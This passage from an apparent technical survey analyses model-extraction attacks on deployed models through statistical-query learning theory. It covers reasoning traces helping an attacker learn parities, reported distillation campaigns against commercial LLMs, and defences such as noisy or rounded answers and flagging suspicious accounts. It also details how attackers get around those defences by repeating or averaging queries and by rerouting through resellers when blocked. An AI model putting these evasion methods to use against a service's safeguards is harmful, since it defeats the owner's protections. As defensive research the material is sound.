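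This is good evidence of structure, but it does not meet the learning theorem's requirements. The theorem assumes that the error of the best rank-d approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/dᶜ, where c is a large constant. On a model with 1 billion parameters, the error shrank only as 1/d^0.1 for ranks between 5 and 500. At that rate, halving the error requires multiplying the rank by 1,024. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap but still consider low logit rank a reasonable description of modern models. For now, the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can copy a real language model affordably.

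### Parity with worked steps

Language models can also show the steps they took to reach an answer. Seeing these steps can make a function easy to learn even if SQ algorithms cannot learn it from answers alone, and parity is the simplest example.

If we write each bit as a sign, with u = +1 for 0 and u = −1 for 1, a parity is a product of signs. Suppose the target is the parity of all four bits of a string, y = u₁u₂u₃u₄, and the learner is not told which bits matter. A teacher can output two intermediate steps, s₁ = u₁u₂ and s₂ = u₃u₄, before the answer y = s₁s₂. For the input 1011, the steps are −1 and +1, and the answer is −1.

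The learner tests a guess by multiplying it by what the teacher shows and averaging over random inputs:

| What the teacher shows | The learner's guess | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer y | Any product of one, two or three bits | 0 |
| Final answer y | u₁u₂u₃u₄ | 1 |
| Step s₁ | u₁u₂ | 1 |
| Step s₁ | Any other pair of bits | 0 |
| Step s₂ | u₃u₄ | 1 |
| Final answer y, with both steps | s₁s₂ | 1 |

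A learner that sees only the final answer can't tell when a guess is partly correct, but if it also sees the steps, it never has to test more than two values at a time.

The reduction is small for four bits but very large for longer strings. A parity of 30 bits out of 60 has about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of positions. If the teacher shows 29 successive products of two values, the last of which is the answer, the learner can test every pair of available values at every step. That takes 79,344 queries with a tolerance of 0.4, and by Hoeffding's inequality about 190 examples are enough to answer them all with a 5% chance of failure. These are ordinary statistical queries, but they do not contradict the lower bound for parities, because that bound assumes that the label is only the final +1 or −1.

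In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved a similar contrast for gradient descent on a one-layer transformer, extending work on recurrent networks by Noam Wies and co-authors. Without intermediate steps, any gradient-based method with finite precision needs many iterations to learn parity. A single gradient update is enough when the training loss includes the intermediate parities and the model receives the correct earlier steps as it learns each new one. A model that has to generate its own steps during training can also learn efficiently if it uses extra data to check them.

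*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) extends the comparison to models that choose their steps at random, as language models do when they sample text. For one class of such models, an efficient method that learned from final answers alone could also learn parities with noise, which probably can't be done efficiently.

These results suggest that a victim model's reasoning traces, the intermediate text it writes before answering, can be much more useful to an attacker than its answers. But a trace that omits the calculation behind the result leaves the learner with the original problem. The theorems concern artificial tasks with short, correct steps, so they do not measure how useful a commercial model's traces would be.

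### Distillation of commercial models

Developers already train their models on answers from other developers' stronger models, a practice called distillation. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) carries a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

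Other efforts are much larger. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), lists extracting reasoning traces among the advanced tactics. It also describes resellers that hide where requests come from, and automatic switching to another route when a provider blocks one.

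The scale of these campaigns is clearer than their effect. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, and a US official told Reuters that it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic has separately attributed campaigns against its Claude models to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these disclosures do not quantify how much China's AI sector depends on distillation. The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It places DeepSeek's campaign between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

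SQ lower bounds give little reason to expect distillation to fail. They concern learners that start with no knowledge of a function and see only its value on inputs from a fixed distribution. Qwen2.5-72B had learned from a vast amount of text before it was trained on o1's answers. Distillers also choose their prompts, and each answer can contain hundreds of intermediate steps. Most importantly, they want a model that performs well on useful tasks, which requires accuracy but not fidelity.

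## Noisy answers as a defence

An owner who can't stop attackers from sending queries can still change the answers by adding random errors or rounding. Kearns invented the SQ model to find learning algorithms that tolerate wrong labels, so an attack that fits the SQ model can still work against this defence. The attacker needs more answers, but honest users also get answers with the same errors.

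### Recovering the true average

Suppose the victim flips each ±1 label with probability η, independently of everything else, where η is below ½. Let P be the average of a query function q under the correct label and P′ its average under the opposite label. The attacker wants P but has only noisy labels, which give the average

N = (1 − η)P + ηP′.

The attacker can also reverse every noisy label and average again, which gives

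N′ = (1 − η)P′ + ηP.

Multiplying N by 1 − η and N′ by η, then subtracting, cancels P′:

(1 − η)N − ηN′ = ((1 − η)² − η²)P = (1 − 2η)P.

Dividing the combination by 1 − 2η gives the true average. For example, suppose q is +1 when the third bit matches the label and −1 otherwise, and its true average is 0.30. At η = 0.25, N is 0.15 and N′ is −0.15. The combination is 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.15, and dividing by 1 − 2η = 0.5 gives 0.30.

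Both averages come from the same sample, but the division also magnifies sampling errors. Each example now contributes a value of up to 1/(1 − 2η) instead of 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality k queries fixed in advance need

m ≥ 2/(τ²(1 − 2η)²) · ln(2k/δ)

examples. This proves the theorem of Kearns: any class that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable from randomly flipped labels, at any noise rate below ½. Kearns also found that practically every class then known to be learnable was learnable from statistical queries, with parities as the notable exception.

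The attacker needs to know η. If the victim draws new noise for every answer, two answers to the same input disagree with probability 2η(1 − η), which is 37.5% at η = 0.25, so the attacker can estimate η by repeating some inputs. If the victim always gives the same answer to a repeated input, the attacker can instead train a copy for each of several values of η and keep the one that agrees best with further noisy answers.

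An owner could also choose which answers to falsify. If values lie between −1 and 1, changing a fraction β of the examples moves their average by at most 2β. An attacker with a large sample and a tolerance of 0.01 can therefore ignore deliberate errors in almost 0.5% of answers. Reyzin cites a general result by Javed Aslam and Scott Decatur, in which the share of malicious errors that can be tolerated is roughly proportional to the error allowed in the copy. Larger shares of well-chosen errors can do more damage than random flips.

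### What the noise costs each side

The table assumes a two-class victim that is 95% accurate before the noise. The attacker makes 1,000 statistical queries, fixed in advance, with a tolerance of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure.

| Flip probability η | Accuracy for honest users | Increase in examples | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | none | 212,000 |
| 0.1 | 86% | 1.6 times | 331,000 |
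| 0.25 | 72.5% | 4 times | 848,000 |
| 0.4 | 59% | 25 times | 5.3 million |
| 0.45 | 54.5% | 100 times | 21.2 million |

To make the attack require a million times as many queries, the owner would need η = 0.4995, which leaves honest users with 50.05% accuracy. The trade-off is poor because the attacker needs only averages, whereas an honest user usually needs the right answer for one particular input.

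### Attacks that need exact answers

Rounding is an even weaker defence against learners that rely on averages. Rounding a score to two decimal places changes it by at most 0.005, so it also changes a correlational average by at most 0.005. That error is within the limit for a learner with a tolerance of 0.01.

Direct recovery of a ReLU network's weights depends on much smaller differences between outputs, often around one millionth, which such rounding hides completely. Unlike rounding, fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 can be reduced by averaging repeated answers, but reducing it to one millionth takes 100 million repeats for every measurement. Gaussian elimination also fails when even a modest share of its labels are wrong. Noise and rounding therefore push attackers away from these methods and towards ones that use averages.

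### Linear classifiers with noisy answers

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, tested attacks on linear classifiers that return only labels, with and without noise. For a classifier of handwritten digits with 64 inputs, an attack on noise-free answers took 900 queries to find the boundary's direction to within 0.0001. When the classifier flipped 40% of its answers, a noise-tolerant attack took 36,546. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, the cost rose from $0.09 to $3.65. The two query counts come from different algorithms, so their ratio of about 41 is only a rough measure of how many more queries the noise requires. An older attack by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek works only without noise.

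Chandrasekaran and colleagues also proved a general result for two-class models. If the victim draws fresh noise for every answer and is wrong with probability at most η on every input, an attack that needs Q noise-free queries can succeed with

8/(1 − 2η)² · Q · ln(Q/δ)

noisy ones, with an additional failure probability of δ. The attacker simply repeats each input and takes the majority label. For Q = 900, η = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.8 million queries, so the specialised attack was far cheaper than plain repetition.

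The result fails if some inputs get a wrong answer half the time. In 2014, Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and co-authors proposed a defence that exploits this by drawing a slightly different linear classifier for each query. The classifiers disagree mainly near the boundary, so honest users lose little accuracy. Efficient attacks choose inputs close to the boundary, where the defence makes the labels almost random. Both attacks that Chandrasekaran and colleagues had implemented failed against it.

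A much simpler method succeeded. The attacker draws random inputs x of length 1, multiplies each by its noisy label y and adds up the results. The sum points approximately in the direction that defines the boundary. Each coordinate estimates E[y·x_i], which is a correlational query, so the defence stopped the more efficient attacks but not an SQ algorithm. The method needed up to 10,000 queries for an error of about 0.1 and about 10 million for 0.001, or $1 and $1,000 at the same price per query.

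Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, add noise near decision boundaries to protect services that predict costs and return the cheapest decision. They prove that the loss to users grows at most in proportion to the width of the zone where the service alters its decisions. They also prove a lower bound on the error of attackers who fit a model to the altered decisions as if all were optimal. That guarantee does not cover an attacker who allows for the noise.

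### Local differential privacy

A theorem about differential privacy seems to support a stronger defence, because it shows that a certain kind of randomisation does confine learners to statistical queries. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. In the local version, people randomise their own records before giving them to a data collector they don't trust. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) proved that learning from such records is equivalent to SQ learning, up to polynomial factors.

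A local randomiser R turns a record u into a random output w. It is ε-private if

Pr[R(u) = w] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(u′) = w]

for every output w and every pair of records u and u′. Here ε measures privacy instead of error, and a smaller ε means more privacy. In a survey method by Stanley Warner, people answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 2/3 and falsely with probability 1/3. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 2, so ε is ln 2, or about 0.69.

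A collector can easily answer a statistical query from randomised records. Each person computes the query function on their own record, adds noise with mean zero and submits the result. The collector then averages the submissions. This takes on the order of 1/(ε²τ²) people per query for small ε.

The converse is more surprising, because a local algorithm may use its randomised records in complicated ways. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues show that an SQ algorithm can imitate the records themselves:

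1. Apply R to an arbitrary dummy record and note the output w.
2. Estimate the probability that R returns w for a random real record. This probability is an average over the records, so one statistical query can estimate it.
3. Divide the estimate by the probability of w under the dummy record. Keep w with a probability proportional to this ratio, and otherwise start again.

The outputs that the procedure keeps have almost the same distribution as real randomised records. Privacy keeps the true ratio between e^−ε and e^ε, so the procedure needs at most 2e^ε attempts on average for each record. To imitate t records with a total deviation of at most β, it needs a tolerance of β/(3e^(2ε)t). With 1,000 records, ε = 1 and β = 0.05, it needs an average of at most about 5,400 queries and a tolerance of 0.0000023. The polynomial factors can therefore be large in practice, and the equivalence weakens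 quickly as ε grows.

Parities are exponentially hard to learn under local privacy, but not under differential privacy in general. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues give an efficient private algorithm for parities in which a trusted collector runs Gaussian elimination on a random subset of the records and sometimes refuses to answer.

### Why noisy answers do not confine an attacker

The theorem does not apply to a victim that randomises its answers. A local randomiser must hide the whole record, including the input. An attacker already knows every input, so only the labels are noisy. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues point out that local learners are strictly weaker than learners with noisy labels. For example, Blum and colleagues' algorithm for noisy parities groups examples by their inputs, which local randomisation would scramble.

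Noise-tolerant learning is therefore not the same as SQ learning. *On the Efficiency of Noise-Tolerant PAC Algorithms Derived from Statistical Queries* (Jackson, 2001) showed that noise-tolerant algorithms based on statistical queries are not always the most efficient. Jackson left open whether every learner that stays efficient as the noise rate η approaches ½ has an SQ counterpart. The algorithm of Blum and colleagues does not settle this, because its votes become unreliable too quickly as η approaches ½.

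The theorem also assumes that records come from a fixed distribution, while an attacker chooses the inputs. If each answer has fresh, independent noise, the attacker can repeat an input until the majority label is almost certainly correct, then use any method that needs exact labels. For a parity on 60 bits with 25% of answers flipped, querying each of 70 random inputs 59 times makes all 70 majority labels correct with a probability above 95%, by Hoeffding's inequality. Gaussian elimination on those labels then finds the parity, using 4,130 answers in total, even though efficient SQ algorithms cannot learn parities.

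An owner can prevent this by fixing the noise for each input, so that repeated queries always return the same answer. Methods that use many different inputs still work, including extended statistical queries and the attack on noisy parities that flips one bit at a time. *Learning with queries corrupted by classification noise* (1999) extended Kearns's approach to chosen inputs with this kind of noise.

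For images, an attacker can average the answers to slightly altered copies of one picture, as in a smoothing attack that *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes. This helps if the victim's noise-free answers are nearly the same for all the copies. To enforce the conditions of the theorem, the owner would have to hide from users which input each answer belongs to, which would make the service useless.

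### Tests on neural networks

In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared fresh and fixed noise on a 100-class image classifier. They added Gaussian noise to its logits until its accuracy fell from 64.0% to about 47%, then trained copies on the noisy scores. A copy trained on noise-free scores reached 60.5% accuracy.

| Answers averaged per image | Copy's accuracy, fresh noise | Copy's accuracy, fixed noise |
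|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | same as fresh noise |
| 4 | 56.9% | not tested |
| 16 | 60.4% | 50.3% |

When fresh noise was added to each answer, 16 times as many queries almost completely undid the defence. Fixed noise made exact repeats useless, though Wang and colleagues concede that a determined attacker could average over near-duplicates. Even with one answer per image, the copied models were more accurate than the noisy victim model. Training on many images averages out some of the noise, much as a statistical query does.

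Noise also worked when the victim returned only labels, but users lost about as much accuracy as before. The victim's accuracy was again about 47%. A copy trained on one answer per image reached 44.9%, and a copy trained on the majority of 64 answers per image reached 56.0%.

In a test on multiple-choice questions, noise reduced a language model's accuracy from 72.0% to 53.1%. Training on 12,042 of its noisy answers did not improve two smaller models, which had gained 3.1 and 3.6 percentage points from noise-free answers. But these models started at 59.0% and 64.2%, so they were already more accurate than the noisy model. The result is therefore weak evidence that noise would stop an attacker who starts with a weaker model. The smallest model tested started at 44.1% and still gained 2.3 points from the noisy answers.

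Wang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, averaging repeated answers is the best way to recover the logits for one input when each answer has fresh Gaussian noise. They give no lower bound for extraction as a whole, where the attacker can combine information from different inputs.

Other tests found that noise gave limited protection. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) reports that its attack still outperformed the alternatives when the victim flipped 10% of its predictions. For two classes, the formula from Kearns's theorem suggests that such noise multiplies the number of examples needed by only 1.6. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) found Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of 0.32 on each score) moderately effective, but warns that noise can harm users who need detailed scores, for example in medical diagnosis.

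Karmakar and Basu attacked victim models that used two forms of differential privacy. In the first, the owner added noise during training to protect the training data. Even at the strictest setting, ε = 0.2, copies of these victims were only 2.3% to 7.4% less accurate than a copy of an ordinary victim. This is unsurprising, since such training hides individual training examples but not the finished model, which can answer without noise. In the second, the victim added noise to its answers. The copies became slightly worse at ε = 8 and ε = 2 and much worse at ε = 0.25.

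### Noise for suspicious accounts only

According to *Let Them Steal* (2026), defences that alter answers share a trade-off between security and accuracy for honest users. Wang and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by adding noise only for accounts that a detector has flagged. An honest customer flagged by mistake gets worse answers but keeps access, so the owner can flag accounts more readily than if each flag meant a ban.

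The defence then depends on the detector recognising an attack from its queries. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) proves that, if learning parity with noise is as hard as cryptographers assume, no efficient defence of this type can reliably prevent the extraction of small decision trees without interfering with honest users.
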